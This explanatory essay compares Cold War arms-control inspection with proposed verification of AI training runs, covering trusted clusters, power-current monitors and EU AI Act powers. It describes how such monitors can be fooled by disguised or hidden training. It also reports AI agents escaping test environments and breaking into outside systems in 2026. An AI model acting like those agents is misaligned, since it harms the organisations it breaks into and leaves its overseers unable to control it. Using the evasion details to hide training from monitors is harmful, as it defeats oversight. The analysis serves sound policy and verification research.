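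The hardest problem for the INF negotiators was a plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile under the ban, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so the plant could have shipped a banned missile in the canister of a permitted one. Inspectors inside the assembly hall could have ruled this out, but they would also have seen how the Soviet Union built one of its newest weapons.

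The Americans instead stayed at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant. Up to 30 of them lived beside it, and a Soviet team lived beside a rocket-motor factory at Magna, Utah. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that the United States devised to identify banned missiles leaving Votkinsk without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The sensor, an X-ray machine, scanned only part of the closed canister, enough to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25. In their model, such a device raises the chance of detecting a violation while adding very little to what the inspecting side learns that it could use in a future conflict.

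The choice of sites protected most of the remaining secrets. Inspectors could visit only the places on an agreed list, which did not include other missile factories. Washington understood that Moscow could hide some violations at unlisted sites, and relied on satellites and the risk of exposure to discourage this.

Many of the places on the list were also losing their military value. Tsypkin points out that the location of a missile base hardly matters once its missiles are gone, and that satellites had already seen most of the bases. In 1961 Zorin had accepted control over disarmament but refused control over the weapons each side kept. Most INF inspections, though not those at Votkinsk, would have been acceptable on those terms, because the inspectors were looking at missiles due to be destroyed.

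The right to inspect also expired after 13 years. Tsypkin estimated that the Soviet Union needed about that long to take a new weapon from research to production, so the Americans would leave at about the time the next generation of missiles reached the assembly line.

### Managed access

Sensors at a factory gate work only if inspectors know which factory to watch. The diplomats negotiating a ban on chemical weapons could not know this, because thousands of ordinary chemical plants could make the weapons. In 1984 the United States proposed inspecting suspect sites at short notice, with no right of refusal for the host. After Shevardnadze accepted the principle in August 1987, Western governments had to consider what such inspections would mean at home. Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites to see how much a host could cover up and still convince inspectors that it was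 complying. In 1991 the United States gave up its demand for unrestricted access in these talks too.

The result was managed access, inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, sets out how it works. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. The host may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. During that time it can remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can also insist that inspectors test their samples only for chemicals relevant to the convention, so that the analysis does not reveal a company's other products.

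The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. Suppose a site has 50 buildings and the inspectors may enter ten. If one building holds illegal weapons, they have a one in five chance of choosing it. If three buildings do, the chance of choosing at least one of them is about one in two. The host doesn't know which buildings the inspectors will pick, so it can't empty just those beforehand. If it keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding weapons there.

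Nobody knows how well this works against a determined cheat, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The United States has also given itself more protection than the convention provides. A 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

In one respect, managed access suits a nuclear test ban better than a chemical weapons ban, because a chemist can clean a laboratory in 108 hours but nobody can remove the radioactive debris of an underground explosion from the rock. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The host may restrict access to sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. This offers an answer to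 the problem Kennedy raised in 1962 of a tremor near a secret defence installation. A cheating state could dig the shaft inside a restricted site, but inspectors would then know from the restrictions which twentieth of the area most deserved suspicion. The treaty has not taken effect because too few of the necessary states have ratified it, so these rules also remain untested.

### What the limits could not hide

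Inspections reveal some information even when everyone follows the rules. A cover over a machine hides its design but still shows inspectors its rough size and that the host wants to hide it. At Votkinsk the sensor protected the design of the SS-25, but the Americans at the gate could still count how many missiles left the plant. This did Moscow little harm in 1987, but in 1961 a count of its missiles would have revealed the secret Khrushchev most needed to keep.

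Listing a site reveals its location. Moscow could accept this for missiles it was about to destroy, but a government that relies on hiding a small force cannot list the bases it means to keep. A test ban would have avoided the problem, because a country could let inspectors search a mountainside without declaring its missile bases. The restricted zones of the 1996 treaty partly reintroduce the problem, because a host has to mark a place on the map before it can keep inspectors out.

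Inspectors can also learn from the people they meet. The article in the Soviet Defence Ministry's newspaper expressed concern that Americans would learn about the quality and morale of Soviet personnel, and about weapons still being designed, which satellites could not show them. Escorts can limit such conversations, but they also talk to the inspectors themselves. Tsypkin thought that contact between Soviet and American personnel probably worried Moscow more than anything the inspectors would see at the old missile bases.

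All these methods work only if inspectors can check compliance without learning other secrets. A partial X-ray could make this possible at Votkinsk, and a test for listed substances can do so in a chemical plant. It was much harder in Iraq, because the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein.

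## AI developers and states that resist inspection to protect secrets

Inspectors at Votkinsk could use an X-ray machine to tell a banned missile from a permitted one without seeing how the permitted one worked. AI inspectors may not find a check that reveals so little. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of up to trillions of numbers called weights, which thousands of specialised chips adjust over months of training. Many proposals to limit dangerous AI restrict the size of training runs or require developers to test models before release. Checking compliance requires finding out what the chips were doing, and a full record of that would contain the weights, the training data and the developer's methods.

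### Who inspects whom

The Soviet objection rested on four premises: inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying, the extra information helps an attacker, disclosure harms the host more than its rival, and instruments outside the host country are enough to verify compliance. How well these premises apply to AI depends on who sends the inspectors.

If a rival state sends the inspectors, the premises of the Soviet objection apply much as they did in 1962. Khrushchev worried that inspectors would serve a rival's generals, and AI inspectors might also serve commercial competitors. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes checks for agreements between hostile governments. It assumes that the inspected government may be colluding with all its companies to break the rules, and that the inspecting government may be colluding with all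 of its own to steal weights, code and training data.

An international body would reduce this danger but not remove it. The CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would also have to recruit from the few people who understand large training runs, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

A developer's own regulator is not planning to attack it, so the second premise fails in its original form. The developer can still be harmed if its secrets reach a competitor through a leak, a theft or an official who changes jobs. But its government usually wants it to succeed and can fine it for refusing entry, whereas nobody could fine the Soviet government for refusing inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, recommend starting with governments' oversight of AI laboratories while diplomats lay the groundwork for international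 institutions.

A regulator may also need to see very little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

### Three kinds of secret

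An inspector might expose at least three kinds of secret held by AI developers and states: how much computing power they have and where it is, how far behind their rivals they are, and their model weights and training methods.

A rival that knows where a state's data centres are could bomb them or cut their power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge this risk but think that revealing who owns chips is less sensitive than revealing how they are used, because a list of sites gives a competitor little it can use directly. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were. But by then each side had enough weapons to survive the disclosure, which weakens the precedent. A state that depends on three large data centres is more like the Soviet Union in 1961, which did not yet have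 that protection.

Outside instruments can find the biggest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) measures data centres in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. It concludes that sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but that a state could be hiding one of 10,000 to 100,000. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, price 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the hidden hardware would cost roughly $300 million to $3 billion.

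A draft treaty to be led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A site with 10,000 chips could reach that limit in about three days if each chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. So the Soviet claim that outside instruments are enough would be false for such a treaty, even though a large data centre is much easier to see than a tunnel.

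A developer or state may also want to hide how far behind it is. Outsiders can judge roughly where a developer stands from its released models, but they cannot tell whether it has something better in reserve. A lagging developer can let investors and rivals imagine that it does, much as Khrushchev bluffed about his missiles. An inspector who saw its idle chips or failed training runs could expose the bluff. If a state were exposed this way, a rival might stop bargaining once it knew the size of its own lead.

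Both of these secrets resemble Soviet ones, and the side that is behind has more reason to hide them. Weights and training methods reverse the third premise, because the leader has the most to lose. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a matchbox-sized drive. A thief who copies it gets the product of a very expensive training run and can use it immediately, whereas a list of missile bases helps only someone prepared to start a war. Methods can be even easier to take, since an inspector might simply remember a good idea.

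The CIA had a similar worry about American weapons designs in 1951, but this mattered little for a test ban, because inspectors did not need to see the designs. An AI inspector might have to examine the equivalent of those designs to do the job.

| Secret | Danger from a rival state | Danger from an international body | Danger from the developer's own regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and amount of computing power | Targets for bombing or sabotage | The same, if a member state's agents are on the staff | Small, since the government can often learn this from permits and power supply |
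| How far behind the developer or state is | The rival presses its advantage or stops bargaining | Every member may find out | Investors and competitors may find out |
| Weights and training methods | The rival copies them and catches up | One leak could reach several rivals | Hackers steal them from the regulator, or an official takes ideas to a competitor |

### Better monitoring as better spying

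Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better technology may make inspection less safe. His test case is an agreement in which the United States and China each declare in advance any training run above a set size and let a joint technical secretariat check records from their chips. Both countries could keep building AI, but neither should be able to surprise the other.

The secretariat might check a declaration by asking how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and how much data passes between them. The same information shows how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

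Better analysis extracts more of both kinds of information. Even a series of bare confirmations that each run stayed within the rules could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. An analyst who combined them with satellite pictures and data on power consumption and hiring might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. The host also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in data that inspectors store today.

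Daley expects this to set off a cycle. The host fears what analysts could infer and hands over less data, so the other side is less sure the host is complying. Politicians on the other side who dislike the agreement cite this doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor "can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

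In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger that inspection will expose other secrets depends on how much inspectors learn about other matters for each added unit of detection. A sensor that catches more cheating from the same access lowers that amount, while software that finds more unrelated secrets in the same data raises it. Daley shows that the danger exists, but not that it usually outweighs the gain in detection. Intelligence agencies will study satellite pictures and hiring with or without a treaty, so inspection adds only what they could not have learned otherwise.

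He proposes a requirement he calls "filterability." The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they see by accident would not be enough. The sensor at Votkinsk came close to this by scanning only part of a closed canister. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Daley calls it conjecture that such a system would withstand a hostile government.

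No filter would help if the leading state doesn't want the agreement. If a small lead in AI might soon become permanent, the leader would lose some of its advantage by giving a rival warning. A state that is behind would welcome the warning, but the leader would have strong reason to refuse the agreement, whereas in 1962 it was the weaker side, the Soviet Union, that refused.

### Checking a training run without revealing it

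Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check what a developer's chips have done. Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and replacing four million chips with safer ones might cost $120 billion. A different approach leaves the chips alone and checks the developer's account of a training run on separate machines:

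1. The developer declares its chips and what it used them for. For a training run, it records the code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.
2. The two sides set up a "trusted cluster," a small, separate group of chips. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, so that the developer can't rig the result. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. It lets out only a little information, such as whether the run passed.
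3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. The cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the later one.
4. Further tests look for signs of a faked record. The starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random, for example, and each checkpoint should show traces of the data the model saw most recently.
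5. Power meters or other sensors on the main chips help the verifier estimate how much work they did in total. The declared runs should account for nearly all of it.
6. Inspectors trace samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, to check that large numbers have not gone to a hidden data centre.

Suppose the record of a run has 1,000 segments and the cluster repeats 30 of them. If a tenth of the segments are false, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If only one segment is false, the chance is 3 per cent, so Baker and colleagues also want tests that take little compute and that the verifier can apply to every segment.

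The trusted cluster works like managed access under the chemical weapons treaty, except that the verifier's machines have full access and its staff have almost none. If it worked, it would protect the weights. It would do less to hide how many chips a state has, because the last two steps depend on counting them, although Baker and colleagues think similar technology could keep those declarations confidential too.

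Much of this is unproven. There is no theoretical guarantee that the tests in step 4 would catch every fake, and researchers have tried them only in limited experiments. Random ordering of data does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns. Even an honest training run may not repeat exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. The sensors in step 5 are also limited, because chips can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their capacity, and power use is not a simple measure of how many calculations they perform. The report concludes that a determined state could probably get around the technical checks until there is substantial further research.

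Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and say that most of the verification methods need years of development. But they add that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, count the chips and install cameras depend less on sophisticated sensors.

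But physical inspection brings back the danger of spying that the technology was meant to remove. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and it would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Its supporters admit that verification might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to build AI far smarter than people could end in human extinction. A government that did not share this belief would find the terms very hard to accept.

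Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need less preparation. But an engineer who knows whether the company broke the rules probably also knows how it trains its models, so interviewers would have to ask only about the violation.

Cankaya's design tries to limit what the verifier holds. Devices on the data centre's network cables would record the traffic between machines, but the verifier would receive only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. A hash changes if anyone alters the data, but it can't be used to reconstruct the contents. The developer would keep the full record on its own premises. Later, the verifier would pick random entries, and the developer would feed them into a sealed room where computers check them against the hashes and report an agreed answer.

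Both sides would supply computers for the sealed room and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and to be fitted to existing data centres within months. The proposal is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to look for flaws in it.

### What the tests of 2026 found

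Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current a chip draws can reveal hidden training. A sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia chip recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, answered queries or trained a small language model. The detection software was trained only on current readings from permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating and no access to the data on the chip. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training the experimenter tried to disguise.

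In a continuous test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, whereas the Geneva negotiators had argued over about a hundred unexplained tremors a year. A single alarm is too little evidence to establish the rate, however, and a verifier could reduce the number of false alarms by combining readings or monitoring only a sample of chips.

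The method also depends on a genuine recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Someone therefore has to supervise the recording at the start, which requires some access to the chips. According to Kimpson, two other studies from 2026 trained software to recognise forbidden work directly and reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43 per cent against a disguise that was new to the software.

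Power readings have a more basic limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter cannot show what form undeclared calculations take, so it cannot show how many of them a given amount of energy could support. The verifier can narrow the range of possible totals by repeating the declared work on its own machines, but energy use also varies with the chip, its software and its cooling.

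Work on making calculations repeatable has progressed further. The *Summary* of 2026 conference papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, includes a prize-winning paper on reproducing a model's answers bit for bit without slowing the chips down. A verifier could then treat any mismatch as suspicious. However, the method covers models in use, not the training runs that most proposed treaties would limit.

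False alarms matter more if an alarm leads directly to an inspection. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published a proposal for unusual computing activity to trigger inspections (AMC 2026). The triggers would be automatic because governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector. This might keep the inspections from going unused, as the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections have. But at a false-alarm rate close to the one Kimpson found, it would constantly send inspectors to innocent data centres, and each visit would give them another chance to learn things unrelated to the inspection's purpose.

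### Military work on the same machines

A seismic team in the Pamirs might have passed an airfield, but the mountainside it came to inspect would usually have held no military secrets. In a data centre, the chips that inspectors come to check can hold such secrets themselves. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships of the weapons maker Anduril with OpenAI, the data company Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

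Vaynman and Volpe think a technology is hard to control when its military and civilian uses are integrated, as they are when both kinds of AI work share a data centre. A government could move its military work to separate sites and exempt those sites from inspection, but an exempt data centre would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. The restricted zones of the 1996 test ban treaty raise the same problem, but an underground explosion leaves debris, while someone can delete the record of a training run.

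*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that missile treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check, while no accepted measurement shows what harm an AI system might do. This is a strong objection to a treaty about what models can do or how they behave, but a weaker one to a limit on computing power, because chips, electricity and heat are as physical as missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. That preparation includes checks that protect secrets, but such checks remain largely untested against a hostile state.

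The American and Chinese governments have shown little public interest in inspecting each other. In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance expressed doubt that China would pause AI development if the United States did. Reliable verification would resolve that doubt, but Vance raised it as a reason not to pause and did not ask for inspectors. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China's July 2025 action plan for global AI governance includes cooperation on safety testing and standards but no proposal to open data centres to foreign inspectors.

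### Trade secrets and the biological weapons protocol

Companies have resisted arms inspectors before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would require states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, receive occasional visits and submit to an investigation if another member suspected a violation.

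On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would not catch cheats and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk." American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. They feared theft much as AI developers fear the theft of their model weights. A drug maker's most valuable asset may be a microbe it has spent years improving, and an inspector who took a few living cells could grow as many copies as he liked.

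Trade secrets were only part of the reason. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls and biodefence, the research governments do to protect against germ weapons. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The US government called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought the bomb might breach the convention. A visit might therefore have exposed government projects that other states would have wanted to question, as well as a company's process.

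In the 1990s, by contrast, American chemical manufacturers helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has rules for protecting business information, and then supported it. This suggests that firms with trade secrets will accept inspectors if they trust the limits on inspection. Drug companies' secrets were harder to protect because they could be living organisms, which inspectors might pick up from any surface they swabbed, even if the machines were covered.

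*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for requiring AI organisations to keep records of meetings, code changes and computing work, and to show selected records to inspectors. This could catch forbidden research that needs few chips. But such records describe a company's methods in plain language, so the developer would have to trust whoever read them to keep its secrets.

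### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has some of the powers that an AI treaty would need. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. To test a model, it can ask for access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

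The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, guard it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. Daley finds duties of this kind insufficient between rival states, because the inspected party has to trust the inspector to obey them. They are more reassuring here, since a company can take the Commission to court. A court can't retrieve stolen weights, though, so testing a model on the developer's own machines would be safer than taking a copy to Brussels.

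Developers have mostly objected to documentation requirements. When Google agreed in July 2025 to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, but it cited legal uncertainty and demands beyond the Act, not secrecy. In the United States, Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forced them to give away trade secrets. Publishing information exposes it much more than showing it to an official who must keep it confidential.

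In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organisations. Both companies disclosed the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the European Commission's AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

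By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and that a spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

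That legal question involves secrecy because developers keep their newest models and methods inside the company, where a regulator that sees only released products would miss them. If the exemption covers those models, the Commission will have the least access to the part of a developer's work that is most secret, which is also where these two incidents began.

The Commission is also a foreign regulator for both companies. It does not compete with them, but European governments would like to have leading AI companies of their own, so an American developer can reasonably trust it less than an agency in Washington. The developer still has much less to fear from the Commission, which has no plans to attack the United States, than Khrushchev thought he had to fear from NATO.

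### Misconduct behind the secrecy, and the risk of theft

A company that has broken a rule will say it is protecting trade secrets, and outsiders will struggle to disprove this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves, but a regulator that depends on disclosure learns only what companies notice and choose to report. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have fallen short of safety commitments and suppressed whistleblowers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that consumer and privacy agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading claims about training data. Even food regulators, which employ many scientists, find it too expensive to verify the labels on many products.

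Theft is also a real danger. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. In 2024 Belfield noted that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Defences may have improved since then, but an inspectorate that held copies of several companies' model weights would be a more attractive target than any single company.

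These facts do not support every refusal of inspection. Ding was a Google employee, not an inspector. A company that gives thousands of employees access to its methods cannot plausibly say that two vetted officials in a supervised room are its main security problem. It has a much stronger case against sending its weights to a government computer or admitting inspectors chosen by a rival state.

The methods that Cankaya and Baker et al. propose could eventually make such claims easier to judge. If a sealed check revealed only whether a run had passed, a developer that still refused would have to explain which secret it was protecting. Until someone shows that such a check withstands a hostile government, refusing a rival state's check is weak evidence of cheating.
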